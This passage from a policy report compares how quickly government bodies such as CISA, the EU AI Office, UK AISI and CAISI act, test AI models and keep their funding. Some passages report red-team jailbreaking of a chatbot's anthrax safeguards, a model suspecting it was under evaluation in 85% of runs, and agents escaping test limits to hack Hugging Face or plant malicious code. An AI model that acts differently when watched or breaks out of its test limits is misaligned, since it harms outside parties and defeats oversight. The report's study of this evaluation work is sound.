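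CISA also needs no new law for each order. It can skip the comment period because, as Yackee and Yackee note, the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters of agency management from notice and comment. The same exemption covers grants, which helps explain why funders such as DARPA seldom have to go through the procedure. CISA's orders apply to only about a hundred agencies, nearly all of which answer to the president and are unlikely to sue.

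Such orders can be weak as well as quick. CISA cannot fine another agency that misses a deadline, and in September 2026 Federal News Network reported an inspector general's finding that government cyber directives "lack teeth". Many private companies use the list to decide what to patch first, but no CISA directive requires them to.

Congress has given some agencies a similar power over private companies. After the September 11 attacks, it allowed the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to issue security directives without notice and comment when the agency judges that it must act immediately. In May 2021, three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the TSA ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyberattacks to CISA within 12 hours. Congress passed CIRCIA partly because of the same attack, but more than four years after the attack, the law had still not imposed such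 a duty on other industries.

The TSA's second directive, issued in haste in July 2021, contained detailed technical requirements that pipeline companies said did not suit industrial equipment. A comment period might have revealed the problem. A year later, the TSA replaced many of those requirements with broader security goals that each company could meet in its own way. It has renewed the directives repeatedly and did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

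### The EU AI Office and its code of practice

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act. The office became part of an existing Commission department, and its five units opened that June. It was planned to have about 140 staff and had more than 125 by 2025. Only one of the five units deals mainly with the safety of the most capable models, while others fund research or promote the use of AI.

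The AI Act took more than three years to pass, but it set out the main duties for general-purpose models in its own text. Developers must document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

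The Act is vague about how to meet these duties, and the code of practice gives the details. Independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 with about a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The code was due on 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, 69 days late but 23 days before the duties began. Some large European companies had asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act, but the Commission refused.

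Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show by other means that they comply.

The code took a little over nine months, while CISA needed two years for a draft, partly because a voluntary code needs less legal care than a binding rule. The two laws also give companies opposite incentives on timing. Under CIRCIA, nobody outside government has to report until the final rule takes effect, so every month of delay spares companies a month of compliance. The AI Act's duties would begin on a fixed date with or without a code, and without one, companies would have had to guess what the office wanted. The Act also let the Commission impose common rules if the code was not ready in time.

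The office's enforcement was designed to start slowly. In the first year it could not fine anyone, and it promised to treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A fine soon after August 2026 would be unusual for the Commission, because it has to gather evidence, state its objections and hear the company's reply. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. AI companies release several generations of models in two years. The office can act sooner by demanding documents, testing a model itself or asking a company to fix a problem, and these powers may matter more than the fines.

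### Ways to bind companies sooner

Congress could have taken the AI Act's approach in CIRCIA by writing a basic definition of covered companies into the law and starting the duty on a fixed date. The first definition would have been crude, but CISA could have refined it later by rule. Similarly, the Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. Under CIRCIA, every later amendment must also go through notice and comment.

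Congress can also tell an agency to issue a binding rule first and finish consulting afterwards. In October 2006 it gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write interim security rules for high-risk chemical plants. The department published a draft in December, took comments for about six weeks and issued the rules in April 2007. It could move that fast partly because the law barred it from rejecting a plant's security plan because it included or lacked any particular measure. The rules therefore set broad aims, such as detecting and delaying an intruder, and detailed guidance followed in 2009.

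Rules of this kind move work from the people who write them to the people who enforce them. By late 2011 the department had not approved any plant's security plan, and in 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the plans still waiting. The AI Office could have the same problem. The safety chapter of its code asks each company to write its own framework for managing severe risks. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but the office needs staff who can tell a good framework from a bad one.

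Technical details can also come late when a law leaves others to write them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, largely because the supporting technical standards were not ready. In the United States, an agency that relies on guidance must not enforce it as though it were a rule. In 2000 a federal appeals court threw out an EPA guidance document on monitoring air pollution for that reason.

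In this record, the best tool for a sudden danger is a power that the legislature granted beforehand. The TSA could act in three weeks because Congress had given it the power to do so twenty years earlier. To reduce the risk of abuse, a legislature can limit such a power to a few companies and a short list of triggers, as CISA does with its catalog. It could also make each order expire unless the agency opens it to public comment within, say, six months. The TSA's directives do expire, but the agency can renew them, and it took more than three years to propose the permanent rule that would have given pipeline companies a formal chance to object.

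## Testing AI models before and after release

The TSA could give pipeline companies binding orders three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack because Congress had granted it that power years earlier. UK AISI has no power over AI companies. It tests the models that developers choose to share, tells the developers and the government what it finds, and publishes some of the results. It has still become quick at this work. In April 2026, it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability.

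### The institute from 2023 to 2026

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told the New York Times (republished in The Star) that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. His government's Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute had two dozen researchers by February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024) and over a hundred technical experts by October 2026. The government has backed it with £360 million.

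The AI Security Institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year* by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer. Ministers said the total had passed 30 by October 2025, which implies about as many in the second year. The yearly count barely rose as the staff grew, probably because each test became longer and harder. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024. That rate had risen to 50% by the time of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so the testers had to keep writing harder tasks.

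Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a Commons committee that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias, which had been part of its early work. In one early experiment, a chatbot recommended a career in diplomacy to an imaginary teenager 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time when they were less affluent. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It warned that security flaws in frontier models make them risky to use in national security work.

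The institute has had at least three directors in three years. Oliver Ilott ran it in the first year, and by May 2026 Adam Beaumont, a former senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director. Henry de Zoete has since taken over. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

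Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 30 November the institute's website still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is unclear to outsiders which department it formally belongs to, but its directors can write to the prime minister and get an answer within a day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists £500 million of new money for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, with no separate figure for the institute.

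### How the institute tests a model

The institute cannot test every model, so it first selects those likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It estimates this mainly from the computing power used to train them, and also considers how widely available they will be.

The institute then needs the developer's agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the leading companies and several governments agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, but the institute settles the details with each company. Companies that have shared models before can presumably skip much of this negotiation, so it takes longest with a new partner or a new kind of access.

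Next, the developer lets the institute use the model. Developers normally use filters to block dangerous requests, but they let the institute switch some of these off so that testers can measure the model's full abilities, which a criminal who got past the filters could use. The developer decides when the institute gets the model and when the public does. If the two dates are close together, the institute has to shorten its tests.

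The slowest part of testing is the preparation. The testers first map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, such as an attack on a power company, and then write tests for the steps along the way. To test knowledge, they write hundreds of questions with expert marking guides. They check a second AI model's marks against human ones, then use it to grade the answers. To test hacking skills, they build "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They also run the tests on older models and on people, because a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Ilott and Leung wrote that building these sets of tests had taken thousands of hours.

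Once the model arrives, the testers also have to find out how to get its best performance. A model may fail a task because someone phrased the request badly or did not give it the right software tools. Testers try different instructions, connect the model to other programs, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. They cannot prove this way that they have reached the model's limit, so someone has to decide when to stop.

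The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot scheme with three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level leads to testing at the next.

| Level | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Methods tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some work by subject experts | One to two weeks |
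| Elevated | Full attacks by experts, sometimes trials with volunteers | Several weeks |

The institute called the scheme an ideal it was working toward, so actual times may differ. A model that triggered all three levels would need a month or more of testing, and a developer ready to release it may not want to wait that long.

In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's staff test a chatbot's safeguards by asking it how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In 2023 the institute found that simple prompting could defeat some safeguards immediately and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Safeguards may have improved since then, but the times are not strictly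 comparable because the attackers and models were different.

Trials with volunteers take the longest. The institute gives some people an AI model and others ordinary tools such as a search engine, sets them all the same task, and measures how much the AI helps. These trials come closest to showing whether a model would help a real amateur do harm. But the task has to resemble the dangerous one without being dangerous, and the institute does not have the resources to run such trials on every subject.

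The testers then send their findings to the developer, which can fix problems and let them test the model again. They share some results with government bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. They publish results last, if at all, because a detailed account of how a model helps with making a weapon could itself help someone make one.

Light testing takes one to two weeks, but the tests themselves take a few days, so checking and writing up the results can take longer than testing. Those steps are hard to cut, since a mistaken public warning would make developers and ministers lose trust in the institute. Waiting time for access is easier to reduce in principle, but that depends on the company.

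Testing continues after release. Developers update models and connect them to new tools, and outsiders find better ways of using them, so old test results can understate a model's risks. Some models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. The AI Security Institute estimates that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. So if a test finds a dangerous skill in a closed model today, the government may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

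### Six days for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations. The AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from two kinds of test.

The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged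 16 steps.

The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success on it therefore shows that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems, but is little evidence that it can attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the equipment. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and performance was still improving at that limit. The results therefore probably underestimate the model's ability.

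Six days was enough because the institute had already done most of the work. It had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, first by questioning them in chat, then with capture-the-flag challenges, and then with simulated networks. It had results from many older models to compare with the new model's. It had also written Inspect, software that runs the tests and records the scores, and it had a working relationship with Anthropic. If ministers had founded the institute in April 2026, it could not have done this in six days, whatever its budget.

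The six days between the two public announcements may understate how long testing took, because the institute may have had the model before the first one. The findings also cover only hacking, which is unusually quick to test because a model either captures the flag or does not. Testing whether a model helps someone grow a dangerous bacterium requires experts to judge its answers and perhaps volunteers to try them out, and a volunteer trial could not be done in six days, however well prepared.

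The results also went out of date quickly. In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. Because models have now completed both simulated networks, the institute needs harder ones, with active defenders, to tell the next models apart. Building these is likely to be the main limit on how fast it can work.

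### The American institute's first year

The US government announced its own institute, now called CAISI, a day before the British launch, but the institute did not sign its first agreements with developers until August 2024. By then the British institute had been testing unreleased models for at least six months. The agreements gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

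The British had a head start because they took over a working taskforce, while the Americans had to build a team from nothing. The British also began testing based on promises that companies had made at Bletchley Park, while the Americans waited for signed agreements. Waiting delayed American testing by months but gave both sides written terms, though these were still voluntary.

The Americans then caught up quickly, partly by working with the British. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to make their testing methods compatible, and that autumn they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published the results in November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and followed with a joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December. Borrowing a partner's tests is probably the easiest way for a new evaluator to speed up, but it works only while both governments want to cooperate.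 By September 2026 the White House was trying to keep new models away from British testers.

### What an evaluator cannot do

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that officials wanted to secure American systems first. Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Opus 5.5 launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not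 submitted a model.

The White House reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. The institute had not caused the interruption and could not end it. Although it was short, several new models came out during or around it.

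The institute also has no authority over releases. It does not certify models as safe, and it has told developers that it is not responsible for their decisions. It has found major weaknesses in every leading model it has tested. Outsiders cannot tell whether its findings ever delayed a launch, because its conversations with developers are private.

A third limit is that the institute can observe how a finished model behaves in a test, but not the data or methods used to train it. This matters more if the model can recognize the test, because a model that behaves well only when it expects an examiner would pass. When the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that someone was examining it (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

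The directors' letter of 29 November makes this gap look more serious. Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. De Zoete and Burnikell told the prime minister that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. Faisal quotes them as also writing that nobody knows how to make sure a model always acts as its developers intend, and that developers' ability to monitor AI could weaken as AI does more of the work. Much of their evidence came from the companies, such as Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can observe this kind of work directly, which the institute mostly cannot do.

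The institute also does not publish most of what it knows. It keeps its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare models for the tests, and it withholds results that are commercially sensitive or useful to criminals. These are good reasons, but Parliament and the public can judge the institute only by the work it chooses to show.

Testing at this pace is also risky. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, AI agents with open internet access tried to insert malicious code into a real outside software project. The institute admits in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had not reconsidered that access quickly enough as models improved.

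### Whether the institute should become a regulator

Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an October assessment for PoliticsHome, whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China on powerful AI, but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

The best reason to leave the institute without legal powers is trust. Companies hand over unreleased models, turn off their filters and listen while the institute explains how it broke in. If a finding could lead to a fine, their lawyers would probably want to approve each of these steps. The Mythos test offers some support for this view, because Anthropic gave the model to a British body without legal powers but to no other government outside the United States, and so not to the EU AI Office, which is a regulator. This evidence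 is weak because the EU office could not yet fine anyone in April 2026, and Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States may explain the choice just as well.

The institute can also publish faster because it is not a regulator. A regulator that found a dangerous weakness would have to give the company a chance to respond and be ready to defend its methods in court, where it might have to disclose them. The institute could not have published on Mythos in six days under those rules. Its early findings can be useful even though it cannot enforce them, since they give hospitals and banks a few months to repair their systems before weaker models catch up.

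Ministers have also argued that existing regulators should oversee AI at the point where people use it. Feryal Clark gave this answer in July 2025 when asked about statutory powers for the institute, and Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords much the same that October, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The argument works for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, because a financial regulator already supervises the bank. It works badly for the dangers that the institute studies, since no regulator supervises a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack.

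The case for legal powers has grown stronger in 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chair of the Commons science committee then asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The White House's request in September showed that a third party could cut off the institute's access even when the companies had no dispute with the institute. Burnham told the committee in November that some people at the AI companies had said intervention was needed.

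In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He compared the present to 1833, when Britain created its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The institute has experts, but it lacks a right of entry like the one Parliament gave those inspectors to enter the mills. Burnham's November plan calls for independent experts to check developers' work, but he asked the companies to cooperate and offered them the institute's help.

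A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, which would cover most ordinary releases. It would help least with the most dangerous models, because companies tend to keep those to themselves or to a few customers. For example, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1 in September, when Anthropic was offering it only to American organizations. Companies could also release models later in Britain than elsewhere, which would leave British businesses worse off without making the models safer.

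An agency can have the power to demand access without the power to punish, though. Britain's air accident investigators can demand evidence by law but cannot fine an airline, and pilots and manufacturers still talk to them. A similar arrangement would let the institute insist on seeing a model while another body decided what to do about it. This would probably lose the institute some goodwill, but much less than making it an enforcer. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to establish the institute in law, and they welcomed the power and independence this would bring. Two years later, ministers had not done so.

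Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest relying less on early access. They want the institute to help private testing companies meet a recognized standard and to do more research on topics such as verifying what AI developers are doing. Both would be useful, and the institute could do them without a company's permission. But the institute's advice is valuable largely because its staff have spent three years working with models that few other people have seen, and what they have learned would fade within months if the access stopped.

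## How agencies lose money, leaders and speed

UK AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. Since 2025, its American counterpart, CAISI, has lost two directors and stopped publishing its results. Scholars of bureaucracy have usually expected agencies to slow down for a different reason, their age.

### The theory that agencies slow with age

The economist Anthony Downs set out the best-known version in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). In his account, enthusiasts run a new agency at first. The agency is easy to close until it is large enough to be useful and outsiders are used to dealing with it. If it survives and grows, it attracts ambitious people because growth creates promotions. When growth slows, many of them move to newer agencies, and the people who stay increasingly want to protect their positions.

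Meanwhile the agency adds rules to avoid repeating old mistakes, and its officials start to care more about preserving it than about its original job. Downs concluded that agencies become more conservative with age unless they grow very quickly or replace many of their staff. He also thought old agencies seldom die, so the best time to abolish one is soon after its founding.

DARPA's long survival fits his exception, since its program managers leave after a few years. DIU fits the main theory a little, because it took longer to sign agreements in 2022 than in 2019. But it also received nearly four times as many proposals, so workload may explain the slowdown better than age.

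Downs argued mostly from logic and examples. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman later checked the claim about survival in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), and found that 148 of 175 US federal organizations from 1923 still existed in 1973. His method missed any agency that was both created and ended between those years. David Lewis included such agencies in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), and found that 62% of the agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that changes in political control were a main cause.

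Lewis's finding matches recent events better than the theory of aging does. CAISI was less than two years old when its troubles began, and CISA was about six.

### CAISI's new name and small budget

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute, however, had never had the power to restrict anyone. The renamed center's mission was to evaluate and promote American AI while keeping it secure.

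The name change did not visibly slow testing. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. By June 2026 it had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. UK AISI also changed its name and focus in 2025 and kept up its pace.

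Money was a more serious handicap. The table compares one year's money for six of the agencies.

| Agency | Kind | One year's money |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Funder | $4.3 billion (fiscal 2026) |
| CISA | Regulator in part | About $2.9 billion (fiscal 2024, before the cuts) |
| DIU | Buyer | $983 million (fiscal 2024) |
| ARIA | Funder | £152 million spent (2025–26) |
| UK AISI | Evaluator | £66 million |
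| CAISI | Evaluator | $10 million |

Funders and buyers pass most of their money on to other organizations, while an evaluator spends it on specialists and computing, so their budgets are only loosely comparable. Even so, CAISI's whole budget of $10 million is about a third of what a single DARPA program manager had to spend each year in 2018. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office space, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's.

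In April 2026, a group of members of Congress asked for larger budgets in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A draft bill would authorize $100 million for CAISI, but a June attempt to add more money to a separate bill failed because of a procedural rule, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. The department ousted him after four days, according to Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China. Officials instead told Mitchell that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had found out about his time at Anthropic. The Pentagon had by then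 declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. It had not done so by early November. Arvind Raman was then running both CAISI and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which he had taken over only on 30 June.

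An acting head can keep routine tests going but may put off hiring senior people or committing to long projects, since a permanent director would want a say in both. No public evidence shows whether this happened at CAISI, although none of its teams was advertising jobs at the end of September.

### The June order and the end of public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily share those models with the government for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. An earlier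 draft had allowed 90 days.

The order does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out that most of the main developers already had agreements with CAISI, so the order largely extended an existing practice to more agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing budgets, with no new money, and left unclear who would do much of the technical work, including the benchmarking.

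A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the story, the instruction came amid worries that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order had given CAISI's work to a new group.

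Members of both parties criticized the pause. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) refers to gaps in CAISI's latest work, which suggests the center was still releasing something that summer. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

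The danger the officials raised is a reason to withhold some results, but it cannot justify publishing nothing. UK AISI withholds some results for the same reason and still publishes summaries, as it did for Mythos Preview.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI got its second new name after a September order, described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that also led the Pentagon to rename its AI office. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story in which two former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

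Critics worry that the White House could change or bury CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention, and perhaps more money. The second view is reasonable, because the JAIC struggled when it reported to someone well below the top of the Pentagon. CAISI also already had little independence, since White House officials had stopped its reports while it formally answered to the Commerce Department.

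So far, though, the critics have more evidence. White House involvement had ended CAISI's public reports, and by November it had brought no announced increase in the $10 million. The arrangement is also informal, so if a finding came out late or with changes, Congress would have no written line of authority to follow to the person responsible.

### CISA's staff losses

CISA had much stronger protection than CAISI. It had a statute, which Trump himself signed in 2018, and nearly three hundred times the budget. It also served many outside organizations, such as local governments, hospitals and water companies. But according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026), Trump turned against the agency because it had helped debunk his claims that the 2020 election was rigged.

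CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, a loss of 28%, according to MeriTalk. Its acting director told Congress that the number fell further during the 2026 shutdown. By November the agency had lost about a third of its staff and $385 million of its budget, according to *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026). It still kept getting new work. The June order gave it 30 days to issue new directives to civilian agencies and made it a partner in the classified testing of AI models.

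CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew after months of waiting. The department removed one acting director in February 2026, and Nick Andersen has filled the post since then. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir. A Democratic and a Republican senator then planned to place holds on him, which can delay a vote, according to DiMolfetta's *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (2026). They objected to his remarks about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. If the Senate does not confirm him by 3 January 2027, Trump will have to nominate him again.

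The clearest sign that CISA has slowed is its delays with the incident reporting rule, though the lack of a settled policy also contributed to those delays. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator the agency had become less responsive, and that the official behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware had left. The complaints come from people who want the agency to have more money, and no published figures show how quickly it answers calls for help. In August, House Democrats asked GAO to investigate.

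The agency began rebuilding in 2026. In March, Andersen planned to hire about 300 people, roughly a third of the number it had lost. Six months later, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). A government can shrink a security agency much faster than it can restore it, because employees can leave within weeks while their replacements may wait months for vetting. The replacements also will not have the same experience.

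The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 also gives recruits a reason to hesitate. Greig notes that it would eliminate nearly 900 more positions and cut over $700 million. Some of those positions may already be empty, and Congress may reject the cuts, but a specialist with another job offer might not want to wait to find out.

### Two agencies that closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members expert advice on technology. Over two decades the office produced about 750 reports on subjects from missile defense to medical technology. It had roughly 200 staff and, toward the end, cost about $22 million a year. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats supervised it.

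Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections, promising to cut spending, including Congress's own. The House voted in 1995 to keep the office open with a smaller budget, but the final spending law provided only enough money to shut it down, and it closed that September. Some Republicans had resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defense plans. Others complained that its reports, which often took well over a year, arrived after Congress had made its decisions. The office's slowness was probably one cause of its loss of support, and possibly also a result of it.

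18F was a team of software engineers and designers founded in 2014 inside the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the US government's buildings and shared services. Other agencies paid it to build websites and help them buy software. It had no statute of its own. On 1 March 2025, the head of GSA's technology staff emailed 18F's employees in the middle of the night to say that their unit was closing. At the time, 18F was rebuilding the National Weather Service's website.

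An inspector general found in 2016 that 18F had lost more than $31 million since its launch, partly because its staff spent about half their time on work that no agency was paying for. A later report criticized its computer security. But these findings were years old when 18F closed and do not seem to have been the reason. The administration was cutting technology staff across the government that spring, and the Defense Digital Service lost nearly all its staff in the same weeks.

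### Which protections worked

A statute makes an agency harder to abolish but does little to secure its budget or staff. 18F closed overnight, while the administration would need Congress's agreement to close CISA. The Office of Technology Assessment still legally exists because Congress never repealed the law that created it, but it has no money or employees. ARIA's protection from dissolution likewise does little to secure its budget or staff.

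Legal duties do not guarantee publication either. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has had its own statute since 1983, and Congress gave it more work in 1986 after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about an armored vehicle. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office back, and in 2026 the department ended its public reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Two evaluators with very different legal positions lost their public reports in the same year. Stopping publication is an easy way to weaken an evaluator because it requires no layoffs and testing can continue.

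Funding from outside the annual budget protects an agency from its legislature more than from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to police lenders, is funded by the Federal Reserve, so Congress cannot cut off its money through annual spending bills. In February 2025 a new acting director declined to request the next installment and told staff to stop most of their work. The administration then tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, and a court intervened. Congress cut the bureau's funding limit by nearly half that July.

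Clients help an agency only if they have power of their own. The Office of Technology Assessment worked mainly for committee chairs, who were Democrats in its last years and lost their posts after the 1994 elections. 18F's clients were federal agencies facing the same cuts. In-Q-Tel has fared better because its client, the CIA, also controls its money. CAISI's most influential supporters are the AI companies, and OpenAI has asked for it to be strengthened. Their support is useful, but relying on it is awkward for an evaluator that may have to criticize their models.

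Support from both parties seems to have helped most in Britain. A Conservative prime minister founded UK AISI, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it and increased its funding, although it has no statutory basis. CAISI's supporters in both parties are in Congress, but the president's officials decide whether it may publish. Letters from senators cannot change that unless Congress puts conditions into a law or a budget. This compares only two agencies, and the countries' politics differ in many ways, but the backing of whoever runs the government appears to matter more than an agency's legal form.

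### When protection helps the wrong agency

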